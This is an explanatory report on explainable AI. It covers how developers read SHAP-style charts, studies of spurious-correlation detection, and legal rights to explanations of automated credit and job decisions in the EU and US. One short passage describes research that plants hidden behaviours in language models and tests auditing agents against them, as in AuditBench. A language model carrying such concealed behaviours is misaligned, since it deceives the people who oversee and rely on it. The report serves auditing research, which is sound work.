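Engineers were by far the most common readers of explanations in these interviews. The credit-risk company hoped to show its explanations to borrowers one day but had not done so. Organisations held back from sharing explanations more widely, partly because the explanations often conflicted with what experts believed. Sometimes this happened because the model had picked up a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no causal basis. Some explanations also took too long to compute, and others risked leaking private training data.

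Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, drew the same conclusion from a workshop held with the Partnership on AI, a research organisation whose members include companies and civil society groups. The 33 participants included developers, lawyers and policymakers. One said that data scientists had heard of explanation tools but were "clueless about how to use" them. The two papers share several authors, and the second relies on the first for its main claim, so together they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

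Explanation tools have since become common, at least in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that 81 per cent of respondents using AI had some explanation method, but neither figure shows who reads the explanations.

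Developers' reasons for using explanations may have shifted from debugging towards justifying outputs to other people. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on software that processes text. Most wanted explanations to justify outputs to users, clients or regulators, and debugging came second. Eleven found their current methods insufficient. Interviews with 15 people in one speciality can't establish a trend, and developers who want to reassure a client may not give the client an explanation they can understand.

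The best recent evidence on that difference comes from Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. They describe debugging by developers as still the main use of these techniques. They asked 194 graduate students, most with some experience as data scientists or software engineers, to explain a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. The explanations were meant for nurses and patients. In the first experiment, nearly all the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image, often without explaining what the highlighting meant. One student printed the raw SHAP values for the top row of pixels.

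The researchers judged that about 88 per cent of the explanations required expertise in machine learning. Changing the wording of the policy the students had to follow made little difference. In a second experiment, where grades depended on following the policy, more students described the device's limits, but the explanations were still about as hard to understand. The researchers, rather than nurses or patients, judged the explanations, and a medical company's developers would know more about eyes than these students. Still, the students had received several hours of teaching on explanation, more than many working developers get.

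### How data scientists misread their own charts

Developers often have trouble with explanation charts, even when the charts are meant for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their everyday work. They then built the same problems into an exercise with US census records from 1994. Eleven data scientists used explanation charts and a printed tutorial to explore a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. The other five used SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees.

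| Problem | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 filled in for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, as two separate inputs | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Records from 1994 used to make predictions today | 10 |
| Only 20 errors to go on when improving the model | 8 |

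Participants noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question aimed at each one and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The filled-in ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but the participant wrongly took this pattern to be true of the world.

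A survey of 197 data scientists used the same records and charts. About half of the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. Only 18.3 per cent of everyone surveyed gave the model a low rating for readiness.

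Hardly any participants could explain what the scores in the charts were. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described the score axis in the chart of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the scores at all, and many of these participants mistook them for the model's predictions or people's real incomes.

Participants' comments suggest several causes in the design of the charts. The axes had labels such as "Shap value" but didn't explain the unit or the comparison point. In the loan example, that would be like printing −9 beside the address without naming the baseline. The charts also used different scales, so participants who compared them by eye misjudged how much each input contributed. One participant asked whether they needed calipers to read SHAP's chart of a single prediction.

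Some of the trust was unrelated to design, as when one participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Kaur and colleagues did not test a chart with clearer labels, so it is unknown how much these would help. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, but the two groups were also looking at different models. More experienced participants read the charts better and were more reluctant to put the model to use.

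Some researchers also confuse the model with the world in published work. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research that uses SHAP or LIME. It criticises, for example, the claim that a positive SHAP value shows an input has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. About three quarters of the papers it reviews include conclusions about the direction of an input's influence. It would be the same mistake to read the −9 for time at address as proof that staying at one address makes people more likely to repay.

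### Faults nobody is looking for

Kaur and colleagues' questions directed people to each problem, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when developers don't know what to look for. They trained neural networks on images, including some networks that estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands. For some networks, they added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty, so the network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. For others, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

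They confirmed each fault without any explanation method. They added the tag to untagged images that the network did not class as pre-puberty, and counted how often the answer changed to pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if each of the three signals changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time.

For X-rays that contained the tag, the attribution maps of the faulty networks highlighted it. The maps of sound networks also gave the tag some weight, although those networks did not use it. A developer who trusted the maps could therefore repair a network that had nothing wrong with it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

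A developer who doesn't suspect the tag will probably look at ordinary X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reliably reveals the fault in that case. However, the fault did change the maps from three of the four attribution methods. For those three, the maps from faulty and sound bone-age networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak on the researchers' own scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some methods may be able to detect unknown faults. But a developer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an ordinary X-ray doesn't point to a hospital tag.

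Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who were warned, only one kind of explanation brought the median down to 2. That kind measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so it works only for someone who already suspects a particular fault.

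These results come from images. In tables of loan data, every input has a name, so developers can't overlook time at address the way they can overlook a blurred background. But tables can also have hidden faults, as the neighbour's missing 60 months shows.

Later work has made more progress on repairing known faults than on finding unknown ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways to stop image models relying on misleading features. Methods that used explanations generally did better, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. But most of the methods need someone to mark which images contain the misleading feature. SpRAy is meant to automate this by grouping attribution maps from many images, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few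 images broke the pattern.

Researchers now hide behaviours in language models and run contests in which an AI agent looks for them. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that only send the model inputs and examine its outputs worked best overall, while tools that examine its internal workings helped with some models. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that help with planted faults also help with natural ones.

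### Checks to run beside an explanation

The evidence supports using explanations to test a suspicion more than to find one. "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate," one of Kaur and colleagues' participants said of the charts. A developer should therefore write down what the chart ought to show before opening it. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing cases that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output that signal is supposed to produce. A developer who suspects that the loan model penalises recent movers too heavily should look at refusals of recent movers rather than a random sample.

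The next step is to test the model directly. The developer can take everyone the lender refused, change time at address to 120 months, leave everything else alone and count how many people now pass. The refused applicant's score rises from 49 to 76. This measures how much the decisions depend on the input, without relying on an attribution method. Whether they ought to depend on it is a question for someone who understands lending. (Finding the inputs behind a gap between groups takes further tools.)

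Developers should count missing values, repeated categories and suspiciously common numbers before making any chart, since these counts would have exposed several of the problems in the census exercise. Delzer and Bender point out that held-back records often contain the same accidental pattern as the training data, so good accuracy on them is not enough. Records from another year or another branch make a better test, provided they include enough people from small groups. A second explanation method, with the same baseline as the first, is also worth running.

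A team can also test its own reviewers by planting a fault in a copy of the model, giving them the usual charts for both the copy and the original, and seeing whether they can tell which is faulty. If they can't, their approval of the real model is weak evidence that it is sound.

### What to write down

Other people can rely on this work later only if the developer records how it was done. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck write and check requirements for explaining a driver-assistance system. The practitioners had no shared idea of what an explanation was, their requirements were too vague to test, and it was hard to trace what anyone had decided or why. A testable alternative to a vague requirement like "The model must be explainable" would be "A reviewer must be able to reproduce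 the score of 49 and the −9 for the address from the file."

For the loan model, the file would need at least:

- the version of the model, the records used to train it, and how the software fills in missing values;
- the explanation method, its settings, the baseline and the unit of the scores;
- each suspected fault, the test for it and the result, including tests that found nothing;
- who reviewed the results, what they decided and what changed afterwards.

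The results of checks matter more than a statement that someone did them. In Nahar and colleagues' first experiment, students often reported that they had complied with the policy when they plainly had not. One student complained that engineers should spend "more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation", and companies also face pressure to spend less time on documentation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal records auditors and regulators need can conflict with developers' wish for efficiency. But without those records, a reviewer who finds "time at address: −9" in the file two years later can't tell which baseline the developer used, or whether the 12 months was a real figure or one the software had filled in.

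## What must a person be told after an automated refusal?

The lender normally keeps the developer's file. The information a refused applicant can demand depends on where they live and what they applied for. A US lender that refuses credit must, without being asked, send the applicant its reasons or at least an offer to supply them. In the European Union, applicants usually have to ask, but they can then find out more about how the system worked.

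### The ten-euro phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets someone subject to an automated decision obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

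The case began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information made her credit standing look very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

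An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had what she was owed. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

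The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The judges first compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the regulation. The Dutch version suggests that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the English and German that it must be both intelligible and of some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so information that is easy to read but useless is not enough.

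They held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't use the excuse that its system is too complicated to explain. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, so that they can give their side and contest the decision.

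The word "actually" matters for post hoc explanations. A second model that predicts the lender's refusals from people's occupations describes a procedure the lender never applied. The judgment doesn't discuss such methods, but an explanation with poor fidelity seems unlikely to satisfy it.

### What the explanation could look like

The Court of Justice also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind.

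If the invented lender refused people automatically in the EU, it could write something like this to an applicant: "We used your income, your debt ratio and the time you have lived at your address. You scored 49 and needed 60. With everything else unchanged, you would have passed with an income of 62 thousand, a debt ratio of 7.5 per cent or 56 months at your address." The letter lists every input and correctly states a value of each that would have led to a pass, without giving the formula.

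A shorter letter that mentioned only the income of 62 thousand would be just as true but riskier for the lender, because the applicant would not learn that the lender had also used their debts and time at address. Someone who suspects that the address input works against immigrants would have nothing to contest. The court didn't specify how many counterfactuals to give or how to choose them, so the lender still has much of the freedom that comes with choosing a distance measure.

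CK did not get everything on the expert's list. The Vienna court had feared that if people couldn't check an explanation, companies could give false ones. The Court of Justice did not give people a general right to enough material to check the calculation themselves. It pointed out that they can separately obtain their own data and check whether it is correct. It also held that if the company's real profile of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

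### Who decides whether something is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a protected trade secret allowed it to withhold anything further. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied access that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a provision because the interests must be weighed in each case.

A company that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the real formula, even if the applicant never sees the formula. But this protection depends on someone bringing a complaint and pursuing it. CK won her first ruling in 2019, and more than five years later her case went back to a court in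 Vienna to apply the answer.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK's phone company refused her, but the duty to explain fell on the company that had scored her. The Court of Justice had provided the basis for this in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. After a lender refused a woman, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

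The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain a refusal, and it usually knows too little about the bureau's score to do so properly.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only where the decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer weighs the refused applicant's score of 49 against other evidence in the file and could well have approved the loan, the lender can argue that a person decided. The rules should still apply if the officer simply approves every applicant who scores 60 and rejects every applicant who scores 59. The article on access requires an explanation "at least" for fully automated decisions, so an applicant could argue that it also covers others, but can't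 rely on that.

An applicant who wants reasons for a refusal has to request them, because the GDPR does not require an organisation to send a letter of reasons after each one. The organisation then has one month to answer, and two more if the request is complex.

### Consumer credit since November 2026

Borrowers in the EU have had a further right since 20 November 2026, when the rules in the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) began to apply. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. It omits the word "solely", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer sign the refusal.

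The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell rejected applicants without delay that they were refused and, if it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment. The directive sets no deadline in days for the explanation.

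This right is probably the most useful of the European rights for a refused applicant, because the explanation comes with a review by the organisation that can change the decision. But it covers only consumer loans, generally up to €100,000, and not mortgages, jobs or benefits. Because it comes from a directive, an applicant in France or Poland has to rely on the French or Polish law that implements it.

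### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for scoring credit, filtering job applications and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The affected person can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

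Article 86 of the EU AI Act would fill a gap for job applicants, because it also covers decisions a recruiter makes after reading a computer's ranking. An applicant rejected this way may have no claim under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the credit directive doesn't cover jobs. Article 86 adds less for borrowers, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

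It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). For Annex III systems, the amendment postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to it, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies.

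The right to an explanation depends on rules that were postponed. Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III "high-risk", is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody has a claim to an explanation before then.

The amended Article 111 helps the lender more. For high-risk systems already in service before the new date, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use, even after December 2027, unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030, so someone refused a benefit could have to wait until then.

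There are also reasons to read Article 86 as already in effect. The European Parliament and Council cited delayed technical standards and unfinished arrangements for checking systems as reasons for the postponement, but a lender needs neither to explain what part a score played in a refusal. Lawmakers also left Article 86's date unchanged when they could have moved it. A refused job applicant loses little by citing the article in a letter. However, the wording of Article 111 is hard to reconcile with this reading, and I expect most deployers to rely on that wording.

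### The US adverse action notice

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice, even if they don't ask for one. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send it. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days. If they do, the lender has another 30 days to reply.

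A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the pass mark or did not meet its internal standards. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might not see how it relates to repayment. But the notice can be short. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

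The refused applicant's letter could therefore read "debt ratio; length of residence". It would not have to mention the 49, the 60, the 12 months or what would have led to approval. A European explanation of the kind suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would contain much more, but applicants receive the American letter without asking, so it also reaches people who would never have thought to ask.

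A lender that uses a complex model may not know why it refused an applicant. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It added that lenders relying on post hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy.

In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB said lenders may not tick the closest item on its sample form's checklist of common reasons if it isn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable explanation.

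The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, and applicants can still sue lenders that break the rules. But the withdrawal removed the CFPB's public statement of how it read the law, so a lender with an uninterpretable model can now more easily argue that it complies and has less reason to fear that the CFPB will object.

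### Colorado's notice and its missing reasons

The federal notice covers credit. No general federal law requires employers to tell rejected job applicants why they were rejected, but some states have begun to require explanations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, jobs, housing, education and public benefits. It covers any automated output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, including a score that a human takes into account.

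After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must explain how to request further details, such as the system's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data used. It must also tell people about their rights to correct factual errors and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

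The act does not expressly require the deployer to tell the person why the system scored them as it did. It uses the phrase "principal factors" only in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires a reviewer who has enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, has authority to override the decision and does not simply default to the system's answer. Someone rejected for a job could therefore learn that a computer's score counted as much as the interviewers' scores, and ask for a review. They might then have to persuade the reviewer without knowing what had lowered the computer's score, even though the reviewer would know.

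Draft rules from the state attorney general's office would close this gap. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August, the notice would have to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If one of those reasons was a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the system inferred something about the person, such as their social and economic status, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data it came from.

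The draft also covers missing data, such as the time at address that the software filled in for the refused applicant's neighbour. If a deployer refuses someone because information is incomplete, it would have to say so and list what it needs to make a decision. A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for an outcome would be breaking the law, which is close to the position the CFPB abandoned in 2025.

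These provisions may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but it has yet to issue final rules, which the act requires the attorney general to adopt by 1 January 2027. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several parts of the revised draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says that it and other consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The department has a reasonable basis for requiring reasons, because the act tells the attorney general to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". Opponents can reply that lawmakers mentioned principal factors only once and chose to give them to the reviewer.

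This dispute affects borrowers less than job applicants. A lender that sends the federal notice doesn't need to send a separate Colorado one if its letter also contains what Colorado requires. A refused borrower in Denver should therefore get the federal reasons and Colorado's rights to correction and review, whatever the final rules contain.

Enforcement is also weak, because only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rights, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of the company xAI's lawsuit against the earlier act. But in the letter accompanying the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, the attorney general's office promises to concentrate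 on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, which suggests that it plans to enforce the new act.

### California's narrower reach

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law and cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

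The business must give notice before it uses the system. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output and how the business used that output in the decision. The business normally has 45 days to answer and can extend this to 90. People can also opt out of automated decisions in many cases, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

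California's rules entitle people to more information about the logic than Colorado's act does, but the refused loan applicant will probably get none of it. The state privacy law underlying the rules exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, and that includes most of what people put in a personal loan application. Zweifel-Keegan warns that such limits may leave many automated systems outside California's rules. Colorado's act covers various kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

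### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Required content | Deadline | Trade secrets | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Request about a solely automated decision with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | One month, plus two if complex | Authority or court weighs the interests | Contest the decision, seek human intervention, complain or sue |
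| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Request about a credit assessment involving automated processing | Clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks | None set for the explanation | No separate rule | Give their view and ask for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Request about a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system; practical effect before December 2027 doubtful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None set | Exceptions under EU or national law | Complain to the market surveillance authority |
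| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | 30 days from a completed application | No exception for principal reasons | Complain or sue |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Plain-language account of the decision and the system's role; reasons under the draft rules | 30 days from the decision | Deployer may withhold them but must tell the person | Correct data, ask for human review, complain to the attorney general |
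| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | Request about a significant decision made without real human involvement | How the system processed the person's data and how the business used the output | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Business may withhold them | Opt out or appeal to a human, with exceptions; complain to the regulator |

In the case of the clerk who typed a debt ratio of 35 per cent instead of 5, an applicant in the EU can ask for their own data, see the 35 and have it corrected, which raises the score to 61. This works even if the lender explains its logic poorly, because access to the data is a separate right.

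The US federal notice might list "debt ratio" without the figure. An applicant with hardly any debts would find that odd and could call the lender, but Regulation B doesn't require the lender to show them the 35. If the figure had come from a credit report, another federal law would let them get a free copy and dispute the error, but here the report is correct and the mistake is in the lender's own file.

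In Colorado, the applicant can ask how to obtain and correct the data. But the act does not require a deployer to correct scores or predictions, so changing the 35 to a 5 doesn't automatically change the 49 to a 61. To get the 49 changed, the applicant needs the human review, which the lender can refuse if it isn't commercially reasonable.

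## What helps people understand and challenge a decision?

A refused applicant can use an explanation to correct wrong data, change their circumstances so that they succeed next time, or contest the decision. Each purpose requires different information, and a letter that meets every legal requirement may still serve only one of them.

To correct an error, a loan applicant needs to see the data the lender recorded, such as a debt ratio that a clerk typed as 35 per cent instead of 5. An attribution score of −2 does not help, because the applicant cannot check it against a bank statement.

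A rejected applicant whose data are correct may want to know how to get the loan next time. An explanation such as "You would have passed with 44 more months at your address" is true but nearly useless to them, because they may no longer need the loan by then.

The same sentence is more useful to someone who wants to contest the decision. A recent immigrant who reads it learns that the lender marks people down for having moved recently, and can argue that it shouldn't. To argue well, they would also need to know how much the address counts and why the lender considers it.

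| Purpose | What the applicant needs | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong data | Every recorded value and where it came from | "We recorded a debt ratio of 35 per cent, from your application form" |
| Succeed next time | Changes this person could make, and how long they take | "In a year, you would pass with an income of 44 thousand and a debt ratio of 20 per cent" |
| Contest the decision | The inputs, how much they count and the lender's grounds for using them | "Each month at your address adds a quarter of a point, because..." |

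### What advice to applicants takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine counterfactual explanations together with the reasons given in US credit notices, because both include only a few inputs. They argue that such explanations help people only under assumptions that lenders rarely check.

One assumption behind advice such as "increase your income" is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Increasing your income could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job, and these take different amounts of time. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. If a better-paid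 job is available now, income seems the right thing to mention, but changing jobs would reset the applicant's time in the job to zero.

That example also breaks the assumption that one input can change while the others stay the same, and so does the loan model, because the debt ratio is a percentage of income. The refused applicant earns 40 thousand a year and pays 14 thousand of it towards debts, a ratio of 35 per cent. The counterfactual income of 62 thousand keeps the ratio at 35 per cent, so it is right only if debt payments rise to 21.7 thousand. If they stay at 14 thousand, the ratio falls as income rises and an income of about 55 thousand is enough, so a letter that gives 62 thousand overstates what the applicant needs by about 7 thousand.

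In the earlier example of moving to another city for a job that pays 62 thousand, the applicant's score also depends on what is held fixed. The applicant scored only 57 because the example kept the debt ratio at 35 per cent. If debt payments stay at 14 thousand instead, the applicant scores 62 and passes.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines a counterfactual explanation so that it specifies which values stay fixed and which others the change works through. The competing definitions of counterfactual dependence give the same answer when no input affects another. A lender can work out the knock-on effect on a debt ratio with arithmetic alone, but predicting how a new job would affect someone's address would require knowing much more about that person.

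Lenders also need a way to compare changes in different inputs. Barocas and colleagues report that research on counterfactuals has mostly settled on Wachter and colleagues' method, which divides each change by the input's typical spread among applicants. A year in a job might then count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, because their applicants differ. With the spreads assumed earlier for the loan model, waiting 44 months counted as the smallest of the three single changes. The standard method would choose this nearly useless advice only because other applicants vary widely in how long they have lived at their addresses.

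Barocas and colleagues would rather measure how much money, effort or time an applicant would need to make a change. But that differs from person to person, so a lender would have to ask applicants about their health, families and plans. The researchers call it a paradox that the lender has to intrude on people's privacy to give advice that respects their autonomy.

### Recourse and its side effects

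Research on actionable recourse tries to restrict the advice to changes that people can make. Barocas and colleagues cite *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), among the attempts to rule out impossible advice and to take account of what a change costs. The lender looks for the change a that minimises

cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ 60 and a ∈ A

where x is the applicant, f gives the score and A is the set of changes the applicant could make. For the loan model, A would allow the time at address to grow only by one month for each month of waiting. Suppose the applicant is willing to wait a year. The wait adds 3 points, and raising income to 44 thousand while cutting the debt ratio to 20 per cent adds the other 8.

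Advice of this kind is more useful for a future application but can be less useful for contesting the decision. If the lender leaves the address out of the search for changes to suggest because nobody can change it quickly, the applicant won't learn that a recent move counted against them. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen for being easy to act on could even conceal a decision based on race and leave people believing that the outcome was under their control. They suggest that the inputs hardest to change may be the most worth disclosing in a list of principal reasons.

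Leaving an input out of an explanation can also make the advice misleading. An applicant who knows only that income and debts count might move to a cheaper flat to pay off the debts faster, and lose points for moving.

The model may change before the applicant has acted, since lenders routinely retrain credit models. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the lender has a new model by then. In some models, a change helps only up to a point. For example, people with two to four years in a job might score higher than those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target could be refused. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that earn an expensive loan may differ from those that earn a cheap one. A lender could describe whichever route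 is more profitable.

A lender could leave the choice to the applicant by listing several counterfactuals or offering an online tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues point out that this risks revealing the model. One letter is enough to reveal the loan formula. Suppose an applicant learns from it that they missed by 11 points, and that 22 thousand more income, 27.5 percentage points less debt or 44 more months would each have made up the difference. Dividing 11 by each of these numbers gives the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and the starting 40 points follow from the score of 49. A complicated model would take far more answers to reconstruct.

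Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. This would cost little. Few applicants could use the disclosure on their own, but an adviser could use it when comparing letters from two lenders. Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, which would oblige lenders to choose explanations in the applicant's interest.

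### Feeling fairly treated and being able to object

Experiments on explanations for affected people have often measured whether a decision seems fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four styles of written explanation on invented cases, all of which ended badly for the person concerned:

- input influence, which lists how much each input counted for or against the person, as a feature attribution does;
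- sensitivity, which gives the change in each input that would have reversed the decision;
- case-based, which describes the most similar past customer;
- demographic, which gives outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender, income level or occupation.

Nineteen people first thought aloud about 15 cases in a laboratory. One approved of a loan refusal because the sensitivity explanation offered alternatives, such as earning £2,000 more or borrowing less. Another was told what percentage of women had had their accounts frozen, and objected: "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with." Several disliked the idea of judging anyone by what similar people had done.

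Binns and colleagues then showed 12 cases to 325 people online. Each group of 65 saw either one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference, affecting only whether people thought the factors were appropriate and, for loans, whether they thought the process was fair. In a separate experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. Style mattered more here, and people consistently rated the process as less fair with the case-based explanation than with the sensitivity one.

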